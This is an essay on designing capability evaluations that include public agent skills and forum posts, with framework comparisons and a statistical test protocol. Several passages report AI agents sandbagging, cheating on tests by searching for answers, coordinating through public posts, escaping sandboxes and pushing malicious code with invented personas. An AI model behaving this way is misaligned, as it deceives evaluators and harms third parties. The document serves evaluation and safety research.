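An evaluator with a good scaffold still misses whatever public skills and posts add, and could capture it by giving the test agent access to the shared pool. The case for doing so comes from safety testing, where a developer wants to know the worst that a release could lead to:

1. The test should put an upper limit on what users can do with the model after its release.
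2. Users can get the public material cheaply.
3. The material makes an agent more likely to succeed.
4. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so the developer gets no second chance if the limit was too low.

If these premises are all true, a test without the material sets the limit too low, and the developer may be unable to correct the mistake. But each premise holds better for some tests and models than for others.

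### Checking the premises

Safety tests are meant to set an upper limit on what someone could do with a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. The tests should come close to measuring everything such a person could get out of the model. Other tests don't need to set this limit. A score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, helps a buyer choose a coding model even if a user with extra help could do more with it.

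The material is easy to download, since one command installs a skill and most are free. Finding the right item is harder, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost most of its gain from hand-picked skills when it had to search for them. Material for harmful tasks may also be scarcer than material for routine work such as sending invoices, although some of it is easy to find, such as the hacking tools that people openly publish on skill marketplaces. The audits of public skills mainly covered dangers to the person installing them, so they are a poor guide to how much of this material would help someone build a weapon.

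Whether shared material raises success depends on the skills and the tasks. The hand-picked skills in *SkillsBench* raised success by an average of 16.6 points, but popular programming skills raised it by only 0.3. Apart from a handful of cybersecurity tasks, these tests covered ordinary work. The claim that shared material helps is therefore well supported for good skills on suitable tasks, but almost untested for the tasks that worry safety evaluators. An average could also miss the danger, because a single public item would matter if it made one dangerous task feasible.

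The premise about recall applies only to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes what the developer gives up: users can copy the model, fine-tune it, host it themselves and pass it on without the developer seeing any of this. The developer of a closed model can still change its filters, watch how people use it, cut off accounts or shut it down. It can correct a limit that was too low, provided it notices in time. (A thief who steals a closed model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloads open ones.)

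### When elicitation can set a limit at all

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the assumption that a test can set an upper limit on harm. It defines a capability evaluation as a test that produces an upper limit on some measure of harm in a particular deployment, such as the number of hidden weaknesses the model inserts into a company's code each month. The developer builds a similar but safe task, gets the best performance it can from the model, and uses the result to estimate the limit on real harm.

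The developer can't test every dangerous user, so it uses a test team in their place. The test can only show the limit of what those users could get the model to do if the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors representing terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists and are probably more skilled, so if they can't get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists very probably can't either.

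Public material could upset this comparison, because a lone user who installs a skill also benefits from the work of strangers. Redwood Research replies that when the open-source community publishes a better scaffold or training method, the test team can read it too and so keeps its advantage. That reply works only if the team actually uses what the community publishes. A hundred contractors in a sealed environment may still do better than one person with access to tens of thousands of public skills, but the developer can no longer assume so. This seems to be the best argument for giving the test team access, since the limit depends on the team having everything the users have.

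Even then, the limit holds only while conditions stay the same. No test team can match the whole machine learning research community, whose future methods might make an open-weight model much more dangerous. Redwood Research suggests that developers should forecast improvements and, if the model stays on secure servers, repeat the tests as conditions change. Repeating a test on an open-weight model could reveal a new danger, but the developer couldn't withdraw the model.

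A model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which is called sandbagging. Evaluators try to remove it by fine-tuning the model on tasks like those in the test. Suppose they have ten dangerous tasks, train on five and test on the other five. A model that sandbags only on secret cooperation with other models will keep doing so if that is one of the five test tasks. Giving the model access to the shared pool won't solve this, because a model that is sandbagging can also ignore a good skill.

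Evaluators can hold a model back by accident too. In RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Redwood Research infers that training a model to imitate people could make it perform worse than it would using its own methods. Human-written skills carry a similar risk. In *SkillsBench*, a skill led agents away from a better approach. A test that includes the pool should therefore let the agent ignore it, because otherwise the agent may score lower than it would without the pool.

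A successful attempt supports a broader conclusion than a failed one. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If an agent completes a dangerous task with public skills, someone else with the same skills could probably do it too, whereas a failure covers only the team, pool of skills and amount of effort tested. OpenAI accepts this in its framework, treating any one-time result as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. The upper limit that Redwood Research describes is compatible with this because it applies to a stated group of users at a stated time.

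### Objections to access

Two developers who test the same model in different months, each with a live connection to public registries, may get different scores, which makes results hard to compare or reproduce. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code for developers, has a safety and security chapter that covers the most capable models. It requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that the same inputs, code and conditions should give consistent results. It also requires external validity, meaning that the results must be a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. Cutting off access to public material makes a test easier to reproduce but less like the way people use agents.

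Reporting both scores answers most of this objection. In the earlier invented example, the developer would report 38% with the better scaffold alone and 48% with the whole pool. Other evaluators could use the first number to compare models and the second to estimate what users might do. Running both versions costs roughly twice as much, although the developer could limit the second to the tasks that matter for its decision. Keeping a frozen, dated copy of the pool would make the second score reproducible too.

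A copy of the shared material would soon be out of date, because people and agents post new material every day. But the test's scaffold will become outdated too, and nobody leaves it out for that reason. Readers can judge from the date on the result how much may have changed.

A more practical alternative is to test without the pool and allow a generous margin. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, but chooses to add them at 40%. The model in the example scores 38% without the pool, so the developer adds none. With the pool it scores 48%, which is still below 50%, so the margin was large enough. If the pool had added 16.6 points, the average in *SkillsBench*, the model would have scored 54.6% and passed the 50% threshold without safeguards.

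The developer can't choose a sensible margin without some idea of how much the pool adds, so somebody has to measure it at least occasionally. The Code also requires the margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and safeguards that fail. A margin based on the average gain could be far too small if a public skill helped with a dangerous task as much as the pivot-table skill helped with spreadsheets.

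Measuring how much a stranger's tool adds to a model's capability helps the developer decide whether to release the model, and it doesn't make the developer responsible for the tool. Developers may still reasonably object to answering for tools they didn't write, and the objection is stronger when a tool would work just as well with models that are already public. The new release then adds little danger, which the developer can check by running an older public model with the same pool of tools. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI both allow the developer to consider what other companies' released models already make possible.

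OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a skill posted in 2026 is not part of the baseline. If only the group with the model gets the skill, the model's measured effect includes everything the skill contributes, even instructions that a person could follow unaided. Giving the skill to both groups shows what the model itself adds. Because this changes the baseline, an evaluator should report the result alongside the comparison with 2021 tools.

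Evaluators can assume access without testing every shared item, which would be impractical because ClawHub alone has tens of thousands of skills and far more possible combinations. They can give the agent a search tool and a budget, or give an expert a week to find the best material. Choosing the budget requires judgement, and the sensible amount depends on who the assumed user is. As a guide, the Code states that scrutiny should be in proportion to the risk and that evaluation teams should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

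Live internet access is also dangerous in itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing in the summer, and that OpenAI then tightened its network access and permissions. This risk is a good reason to use an offline copy of the shared material in hazardous tests, but it doesn't justify testing without the material.

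### What the frameworks require

The EU's Code goes furthest towards requiring access. Following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

Samwald and colleagues require "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They define the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a developer can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors do the same. The elicitation must at least match:

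- what the relevant misusers could get out of the model, and
- the scaffolding and tools in the systems where people will probably use it, including systems that already use similar models if the developer knows about them and can't rule out the same use.

On a natural reading, this covers public skills. A person planning to misuse a model can install them, and every large developer knows that OpenClaw runs on models like its own and can load skills from ClawHub. But these clauses of the Code don't mention skills or agent forums, and a developer could argue that "tool access" means a browser or a command line, not written advice.

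The Code is more explicit about changes after release. Developers must report to the EU's AI Office on each model's risks, and they may have to update the report after changes such as the model gaining access to additional tools or a material shift in how people use it. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code also lists software repositories and public forums among the places where developers might look to see how people are using their models.

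OpenAI's framework calls for "the best presently-available scaffolds", the most capable settings, and a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. This clearly includes public scaffolds if they are the best. The clause doesn't mention third-party tools or shared instructions, although a scaffold with good skills is arguably better than the same scaffold without them. OpenAI also commits to watching for new elicitation techniques and reassessing its tests as needed. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026.

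Google aims to test with scaffolding, computation "and other augmentations" to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model. Public skills fit that description, but Google leaves itself free to decide what is appropriate. Its alert thresholds should give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level, and Google may test more often if progress makes this safety buffer too small. The rule for later versions of a model depends on material changes in the model itself. A growing pool of shared skills doesn't change the model, so Google would have to detect its effects through monitoring after release.

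In the same document, Google warns that other actors may put much more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, which calls for cautious tests. It makes an exception for machine learning research, where it expects nobody to try significantly harder than it does, so it can also use its own researchers' progress as evidence. Google has some reason to believe this because it employs thousands of machine learning engineers, but it has less reason to think it knows every trick used by people who break into computer systems.

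By contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds by a type of user and what that user could accomplish with an AI system, but doesn't prescribe how to elicit the capability. Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will be decisive. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and it publishes its own reasoning in Risk Reports. A safety argument would be weaker if it ignored public skills relevant to the threat.

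The table compares the clauses on elicitation and, for Anthropic, the thresholds:

| Framework | Public scaffolds | Third-party tools | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Implied by known uses of similar models | Implied in the same way | Named, including additional tools |
| OpenAI | Implied by "best presently-available" | Not named | Named, with reassessment as needed |
| Google | Implied by the systems people will probably build | Implied by "other augmentations" | Implied by the safety buffer and monitoring |
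| Anthropic | Not specified in the thresholds | Not specified in the thresholds | Not specified in the thresholds |

Independent evaluators tend to agree. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities and lists access to external tools among the ways to raise performance. METR (2025) published an example safety framework that draws mainly on the EU's Code, but stated that the framework doesn't represent what METR would recommend in the absence of regulation.

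Developers report a narrower range of elicitation practices than the Code allows for. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight companies with the Code's elicitation clause. Its examples include flexible limits on the amount of text a model can process in cybersecurity tests, and five attempts at a question in weapons tests. Both give the model more computation, which is useful but can't supply an undocumented fact that somebody has posted online.

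### Which user to assume

The result of a "misuse" test depends on who the evaluator assumes is misusing the model. Zhang describes a possible attacker by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He argues that evaluators should write down these assumptions before testing, as medical researchers specify their analysis before a trial. Otherwise they could dismiss a worrying result by deciding afterwards that no realistic attacker would have had the skills involved.

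A test of what a novice could do should have the agent search the pool without expert help. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. Such a person may not recognise a bad skill or notice that the agent has misused a good one, so the gain is likely to be closer to what agents achieve by searching than with hand-picked skills. A complete, working tool is an exception, and could help a novice more than anyone else because the novice couldn't have made it.

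A skilled individual can vet shared material, so the test should use the best items an expert can find in the time this person would plausibly spend, and the expert should repair any faults they know how to fix. Public material probably makes the most difference to these users, because they can tell good advice from bad but don't have time to work out alone everything that thousands of others have posted.

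A well-funded group needs the shared pool less and can do more without it. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Where it deals with system security, the EU's Code describes an attacker comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Either group could write and test its own skills and, with open weights, fine-tune the model. A test that gave the agent only public skills would understate what these users could do, so evaluators need to add expert-written material and further training.

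Whether a test assumes access to the shared pool may no longer matter for the most capable models. Zhang reports that Anthropic, after extensive evaluation, couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". If a model has already crossed the highest threshold without the pool, testing it again with the pool can't change its classification, so the pool matters most for models that fall a little short.

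### Which weights and which decision

A developer about to publish a model's weights has the strongest reason to assume access, because it can't monitor users afterwards and they will have today's pool and every later one. OpenAI calls for fine-tuning in tests of models whose weights it plans to release, since users will be able to fine-tune them too. Before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assessed how well they would resist tampering. By Zhang's account, the larger model came within 1.2 percentage points of one of OpenAI's best closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge. An evaluator who tests an open-weight model with today's skills should still allow for later gains, because the result can't include skills that nobody has written yet.

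The developer of a closed model can gather some of the evidence after release. When an agent opens a skill, the text goes to the developer's servers as part of the model's input, so the developer can in principle see which skills people use, subject to privacy rules and its contracts with customers. It can then test those skills and restrict access if necessary. That makes a sealed test before release easier to defend, but only if the developer checks which skills people are using. Even then, someone who needs to succeed only once may finish before the developer reacts.

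Leaving the shared pool out of a test gives models equal conditions, but the resulting ranking can be wrong for buyers who will use skills. In *SkillsBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GLM 5.1 by 9.4 points in the same scaffold when neither had skills, and lost by 5.3 when both had them. A benchmark should therefore give every model the same frozen collection if it is meant to rank agents as people use them, and no collection if it is meant to show what the models can do unaided.

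A developer deciding whether to release a model needs its score with access whenever public material could plausibly raise that score past a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%. If the model scores 5% without the pool, allowing a margin is usually enough, unless the threshold depends on a few tasks that one good skill could unlock. If it scores 38%, as in the example, the developer should run the test with access. If the score with access exceeds 50%, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed, because users will also have the instructions the model relied on.

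After release, the developer looks for changes that would overturn its earlier decision, and the total size of the pool is a poor way to detect them. One new skill might justify retesting a model's ability to break into computer systems if it covers the step where the agent failed, while ten thousand new skills for sending invoices would not.

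## Running a test that includes a public collection

Nobody appears to have published a test of what a model gains from the whole shared pool, including forums, but evaluators already use most of the methods such a test would need. The closest published plan is SkillBuffBench, in which Dong and colleagues compare agents that have no skill, a hand-picked skill, or a library they must search. The steps below extend that plan to a dated copy of public material.

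| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the assumed user and the budget | Established in safety testing |
| 2. Freeze a dated snapshot of the pool | Proposed, though frozen collections of skills exist |
| 3. Label items as human-written, agent-posted or unknown | Proposed |
| 4. Remove answers to the test's own tasks | Established for web search, proposed for a snapshot |
| 5. Scan for malicious code and run in isolation | Established |
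| 6. Run four arms and a placebo | Paired arms and placebos are established, this set of arms is proposed |
| 7. Compare the arms task by task | Established |
| 8. Repeat on later snapshots and add a margin | Proposed |

### The user and the budget

The evaluator writes down which user the test imitates, then sets limits on tokens, hours and dollars for each attempt, and on the hours a person may spend choosing items for the agent. UK AISI has shown that raising the usual limits on computation changes how capable agents appear. If the limits are too tight, many attempts in the logs will end at the limit.

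A gain from a bigger budget can also be mistaken for a gain from shared material. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews an experiment on web agents with added guidance. Their advantage over a plain agent often disappeared when the plain agent got 15 steps instead of 10 and a tidier view of each page. Every arm should therefore have the same limits, and text that an agent reads from the pool should count against those limits.

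### Freezing and labelling the pool

The snapshot should contain everything an agent could have fetched on the chosen date, including the scripts that posts link to and the votes and download counts that affect search rankings. If the evaluator forgets a linked script, the trajectory will show a failed download.

*SkillCenter* (2026) comes fairly close to providing the skills such a test needs. It is a downloadable library of 216,938 skills, including 90,984 from GitHub and 11,389 from ClawHub, and it records where each came from. Software generated most of the rest from research papers and web pages, so an evaluator would keep only the GitHub and ClawHub skills. The library has no posts from agent forums, and its builders did not screen it for security.

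Copies make posts harder to label, because advice that a person published first counts as human-written. About 27% of the GitHub skills closely match another skill, and one skill for making presentations appears in 41 repositories. Software can find copies with nearly the same wording, but paraphrases are much harder to find. In SkillCenter's tests of seven programs that compare meaning, the share of skills flagged as duplicates ranged from 49% to 93%. An agent's paraphrase of a human guide may therefore be counted as an agent's post and inflate the agents' share. To catch this, someone can read the posts that agents loaded on newly solved tasks and look for the same advice in the human-written material.

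Many items will have no known author. The evaluator can include these with the agents' posts and treat the result as a rough upper limit on what the agents' posts contribute.

### Keeping the test's answers out

An agent that finds the answer to a test task gets the same score as one that works it out. Only agents in the arms with the pool can read leaked answers, so the leak's whole effect is included in the measured gain from the pool. Suppose a snapshot holds answers to 15 of 470 tasks, and agents find all 15 and would have failed those tasks without them. The measured gain rises by 3.2 percentage points, slightly more than agents' posts added in the earlier invented example.

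Agents sometimes find the answers during a test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that search agents had retrieved benchmark questions and answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. When they blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Later that year, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test logs and found similar cases. On Cybench, GPT-5 had solved a security challenge three times by finding the solution online, and o3 had done so once. On software repairs, o3 had twice looked up a newer version of the code that contained the fix. Cutting off internet access doesn't stop every leak, since agents also found one Cybench answer in a configuration file that came with the task.

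AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that every model it checked had sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, often by searching for solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed tries and other tricks, such as probing the test software. Asking the model afterwards is a poor check, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

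Agents can also leave clues for one another during a test. Some commercial websites turn each search query into a permanent public page. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* discusses Anthropic's discovery that agents working on a web-research benchmark had left traces of their searches this way. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more direct case, in which an agent in a cybersecurity test posted on GitHub, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents in the same test found and used them. The agents had in effect started a small shared pool, so their attempts were no longer independent.

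To clean a snapshot, the evaluator can search it for the three kinds of leak that *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes: pages that reveal the benchmark's name or question numbers, pages with background that narrows down the answer, and pages with the answer itself. Many benchmark authors put a canary string, a unique random code, in every file. Searching for this code finds copied files but misses solutions written in someone's own words.

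If the evaluator keeps the tasks held out and never publishes them, strangers can't post solutions to them. The evaluator can also write tasks after the snapshot's date, so that the snapshot can't contain write-ups of them. The tasks should also be newer than the model's training data, because the model might otherwise already know the answers. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that leading agents mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had, and did much worse when questions went beyond their knowledge.

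If an answer still gets through, the trajectory usually shows the agent opening an item and submitting its contents with little work in between. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having AI reviewers look for such cases and people check what they flag. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them each task's intended solution. A leak is also likely if the gain is large on old public tasks but disappears on new ones.

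### Scanning and isolation

Strict filtering also discards useful material, so a reasonable compromise is to remove confirmed malware and run the rest in a sealed environment with fake passwords. If the filter is too strict, reviewers will find harmless, relevant items among those it removed.

By default, Dong and colleagues let an agent connect only to the model and any outside service its task needs. They log every request and discard any attempt in which the agent tries to reach a blocked source. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but its security tests allow agents to install software and visit approved sites.

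In the test where agents shared accounts, AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 attempts, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access and is adding live monitoring.

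An offline test can understate the gain, because a skill that calls an online service will fail, though the trajectories will show the refused connections. To test the payments fix, for instance, the evaluator would have to build an imitation payments service with the same misleading success code. An isolated agent can also still recognize that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. An OpenClaw agent inside one of AISI's sealed environments identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures.

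### Four arms and a placebo

The evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks in every arm:

| Scaffold | Material available | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | | |
| Strong | None | Basic scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
| Strong | Human-written | Strong scaffold alone | Gain from human-written material |
| Strong | Human-written and agents' posts | Strong scaffold with human-written material | Further gain from agents' posts |
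| Strong | Irrelevant text of equal length (placebo) | Strong scaffold alone | Effect of extra text |

The arms should run in mixed order over the same days, because a company can change a hosted model without notice. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) compared some of its runs with skills to earlier runs without them, and could not rule out that the model had changed in between.

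The placebo shows whether the advice matters or only the added text. In *SkillCenter*, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% of 1,979 tasks without skills, 83% with skills that a keyword search had found and 84% with irrelevant skills of similar length. Without the placebo, bad advice would seem to explain the 4-point drop, but most of it came from having more to read. (The models in this experiment answered in one go instead of acting step by step.)

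The effect of extra text depends on the model, so a placebo result for one model can't be used for another. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) found that a relevant skill lowered Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on web-development tasks by 4.2 percentage points, while a placebo, an irrelevant skill of the same length, lowered it by 3.3. For GPT-5.1, the losses were 1.3 and 0.2 points.

The placebo should come from an unrelated activity, such as gardening advice for a test of a programming skill, because related advice can have some of the same effect as the skill. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) tested a skill containing rules of news style, with general advice on news writing as the placebo. Although the placebo left out the rules, it led a Claude Haiku model to write sums of money in the required style in 10 of 26 briefs. The model did so in none without the placebo.

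An agent that runs its own searches will seldom open an irrelevant document, such as a gardening guide, so the evaluator can insert irrelevant text directly in the placebo arm. To match the two arms, the evaluator can record how much text the agent loads from the pool on each task, and at what stage, then insert the same amount at the same stage.

Testers can plant a few items in the collection to check whether the search works. *SkillCenter* includes 18 questions whose answers depend on details recorded in particular skills. Models answered none without help and 69% when given the right skill. They again answered none with a keyword search of titles, although the right skills were in the collection. If agents fail on planted items like these, a pool gain of zero may only mean that the search tool is bad.

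### How many tasks the test needs

Only tasks whose outcome changes between two arms show which arm is better. Suppose agents' posts turn failure into success on 10% of tasks and success into failure on 5%. The outcome then changes on 15% of tasks, and the net gain is 5 percentage points.

Chance also changes outcomes, so the evaluator needs enough tasks to distinguish a real gain from luck. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, the smallest gain a test can reliably detect depends on both the number of tasks and the share that change. Rearranged to give the number of tasks, the formula is

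N ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of tasks that change / gain²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. To detect 5 percentage points,

N ≈ 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470 tasks

To detect a gain of 10 points, the same formula gives 118 tasks, and more exact versions give 110 to 115. Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed. Searching public skills raised scores on Terminal-Bench by an average of 2.4 points. Detecting a gain of that size would take about 2,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has 89.

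Many safety benchmarks are far too small to detect modest gains from a public collection. Cybench has 40 tasks, and with one attempt at each, it can reliably detect only gains of about 17 points or more. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that on a 60-task test where outcomes only improve, at least six tasks must improve for the result to be statistically significant. A method that truly fixes 5% of tasks would reach that threshold only 7.9% of the time. When a small test finds no significant gain, its confidence interval will probably include both zero and gains large enough to matter, so the evaluator shouldn't report that the collection adds nothing.

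The 15% is an assumption that a pilot should check. Rerunning the same scaffold reversed about 13% of outcomes on Liu and Han's hardest coding tasks, so nearly 15% of outcomes could change even if the pool were useless. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, a placebo changed about 10% of outcomes in each direction, and the researchers revised their plan to allow for it. If 20% of outcomes change, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 630 tasks.

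Planning software can also underestimate how many tasks a test needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five ways to calculate this number for a paired test of 65% against 60%. The right answer was 1,028, but three of them gave 515 after a natural-looking adjustment for pairing.

Repeating each task reduces the noise from chance, but it can't replace having more tasks. Suppose that four fifths of the variation in the task-by-task differences comes from luck in single attempts, and one fifth from real differences in how much the pool helps each task. Three attempts per task in each arm would cut the variation from luck to a third, so detecting a 5-point difference would take 220 tasks instead of 470. But the total number of attempts per arm would rise from 470 to 660, and no number of repeats would bring the requirement below 94 tasks.

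### Reading the results

For each task, the evaluator subtracts the success rate without agents' posts from the success rate with them, then averages these differences over all tasks. To put an interval around the average, Dong and colleagues draw 10,000 random samples of tasks and recalculate the gain each time, using the same tasks for both arms. For small sets of tasks, Han and colleagues use a sign-flip test in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, which reverses the signs of the task differences in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as large as the one observed.

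*evalci* (2026), which describes a library for comparing model scores, points out that treating repeated attempts at one task as independent makes the error look too small. Related tasks cause the same problem. If ten tasks use the payments service, one post may fix them all, so the evaluator should draw them as a group when calculating the interval. When Kotawala grouped the questions of a large benchmark by subject, the number of neighbouring leaderboard places that the data could not reliably separate rose from four to six out of nine.

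Some attempts will crash. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* counted attempts that hit a limit or ended in an agent error as usual, but rejected those spoiled by system errors. The evaluator should report the number of rejected attempts in each arm, since a large imbalance could create a false gain.

The logs should also record which items the search returned, which ones the agent opened and whether it followed them. If the score doesn't rise, these records help to distinguish a failed search from useless advice. The main result should still include every attempt, whether or not the agent opened an item, because counting only the attempts in which it did can be badly misleading. In a simple example from Zhang, every attempt succeeds or fails on a coin toss, and the agent happens to open an item only when the toss has come up for success. The items do nothing, yet attempts in which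 the agent opened one succeed 100% of the time, compared with 50% for the same tasks without the pool.

Counting the tasks that got worse is unreliable for a similar reason. If every task has a 50% chance of success in both arms, and each arm gets three attempts per task, about 34% of tasks will appear to have got worse by chance. Adding tasks won't reduce that share. Showing that the pool harms a particular task takes many more attempts at that task, or a trajectory in which bad advice from the pool leads to a failure.

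### Growth after release

The score applies to the pool as it was on the snapshot's date. To measure growth, the evaluator reruns the same model on later snapshots with the same tasks, scaffold and limits. The evaluator also has to rerun the arm without the pool, because if its score has moved by more than chance would explain, something other than the pool has changed, perhaps the hosted model or the test software.

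A developer can estimate a trend before release if somebody has archived older snapshots of the public collection. The UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol already describes elicitation experiments as a possible forecasting tool, and a series of snapshots would extend the idea to public material. Each snapshot must have been saved at the time, because forums delete posts and registries remove skills.

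Take the earlier invented example with a 50% threshold for adding safeguards, and suppose that the developer runs the model on 470 dangerous tasks with two older snapshots as well:

| Snapshot | Without the pool | With the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Six months old | 38% | 45% |
| Three months old | 38% | 46.5% |
| Current | 38% | 48% |

The current score is below the threshold. But the score with the pool has risen by 0.5 percentage points a month, and the developer doesn't plan to test again for six months. The margin for growth is therefore 6 × 0.5, or 3 points, which gives

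48% + 3 pp = 51%

The developer should treat the threshold as crossed and add the safeguards. At this rate the remaining 2 points would last four months, so the developer of a closed model could instead test again sooner, but this option is not available once the weights are public.

The trend is less certain than the table suggests. If outcomes changed on 10% of tasks between the oldest and newest snapshots, the margin of error on the 3-point rise is also about 3 points, so the true growth could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 6 points. A cautious developer would use the higher figure, which gives 54%. Growth may also come in jumps, because one new skill can make a group of tasks solvable. A retest result well outside the forecast would reveal such a jump, but only after it had happened.

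Leaked answers can also look like growth. If the tasks are public, people will gradually post solutions, and the score will rise with each snapshot. Keeping the main set of tasks private and adding some new ones each time both help. If the gain on old tasks grows while the gain on new ones stays flat, leaked answers are the likely cause.

Some events should trigger a retest without waiting for the scheduled date:

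- The developer updates the model, or users move to a better scaffold.
- Someone posts an item that covers a step where the test agent failed.
- A registry or forum gets much better search.
- Users complete a task that the agent could not do in the test.

There is little published guidance on such triggers. Yang and Fan recommend collecting new data whenever the skill, the project or the model changes. In their tests, a skill's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another, with correlations no higher than 0.12.

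The developer can watch for relevant posts with little effort by keeping a list of the steps where agents failed and searching new items each week for help with those steps. When a search finds something, only the affected tasks need to run again. Some failed tasks will succeed on a second try by luck, which would look like a gain from the new item, so the developer needs to rerun them both with and without it.
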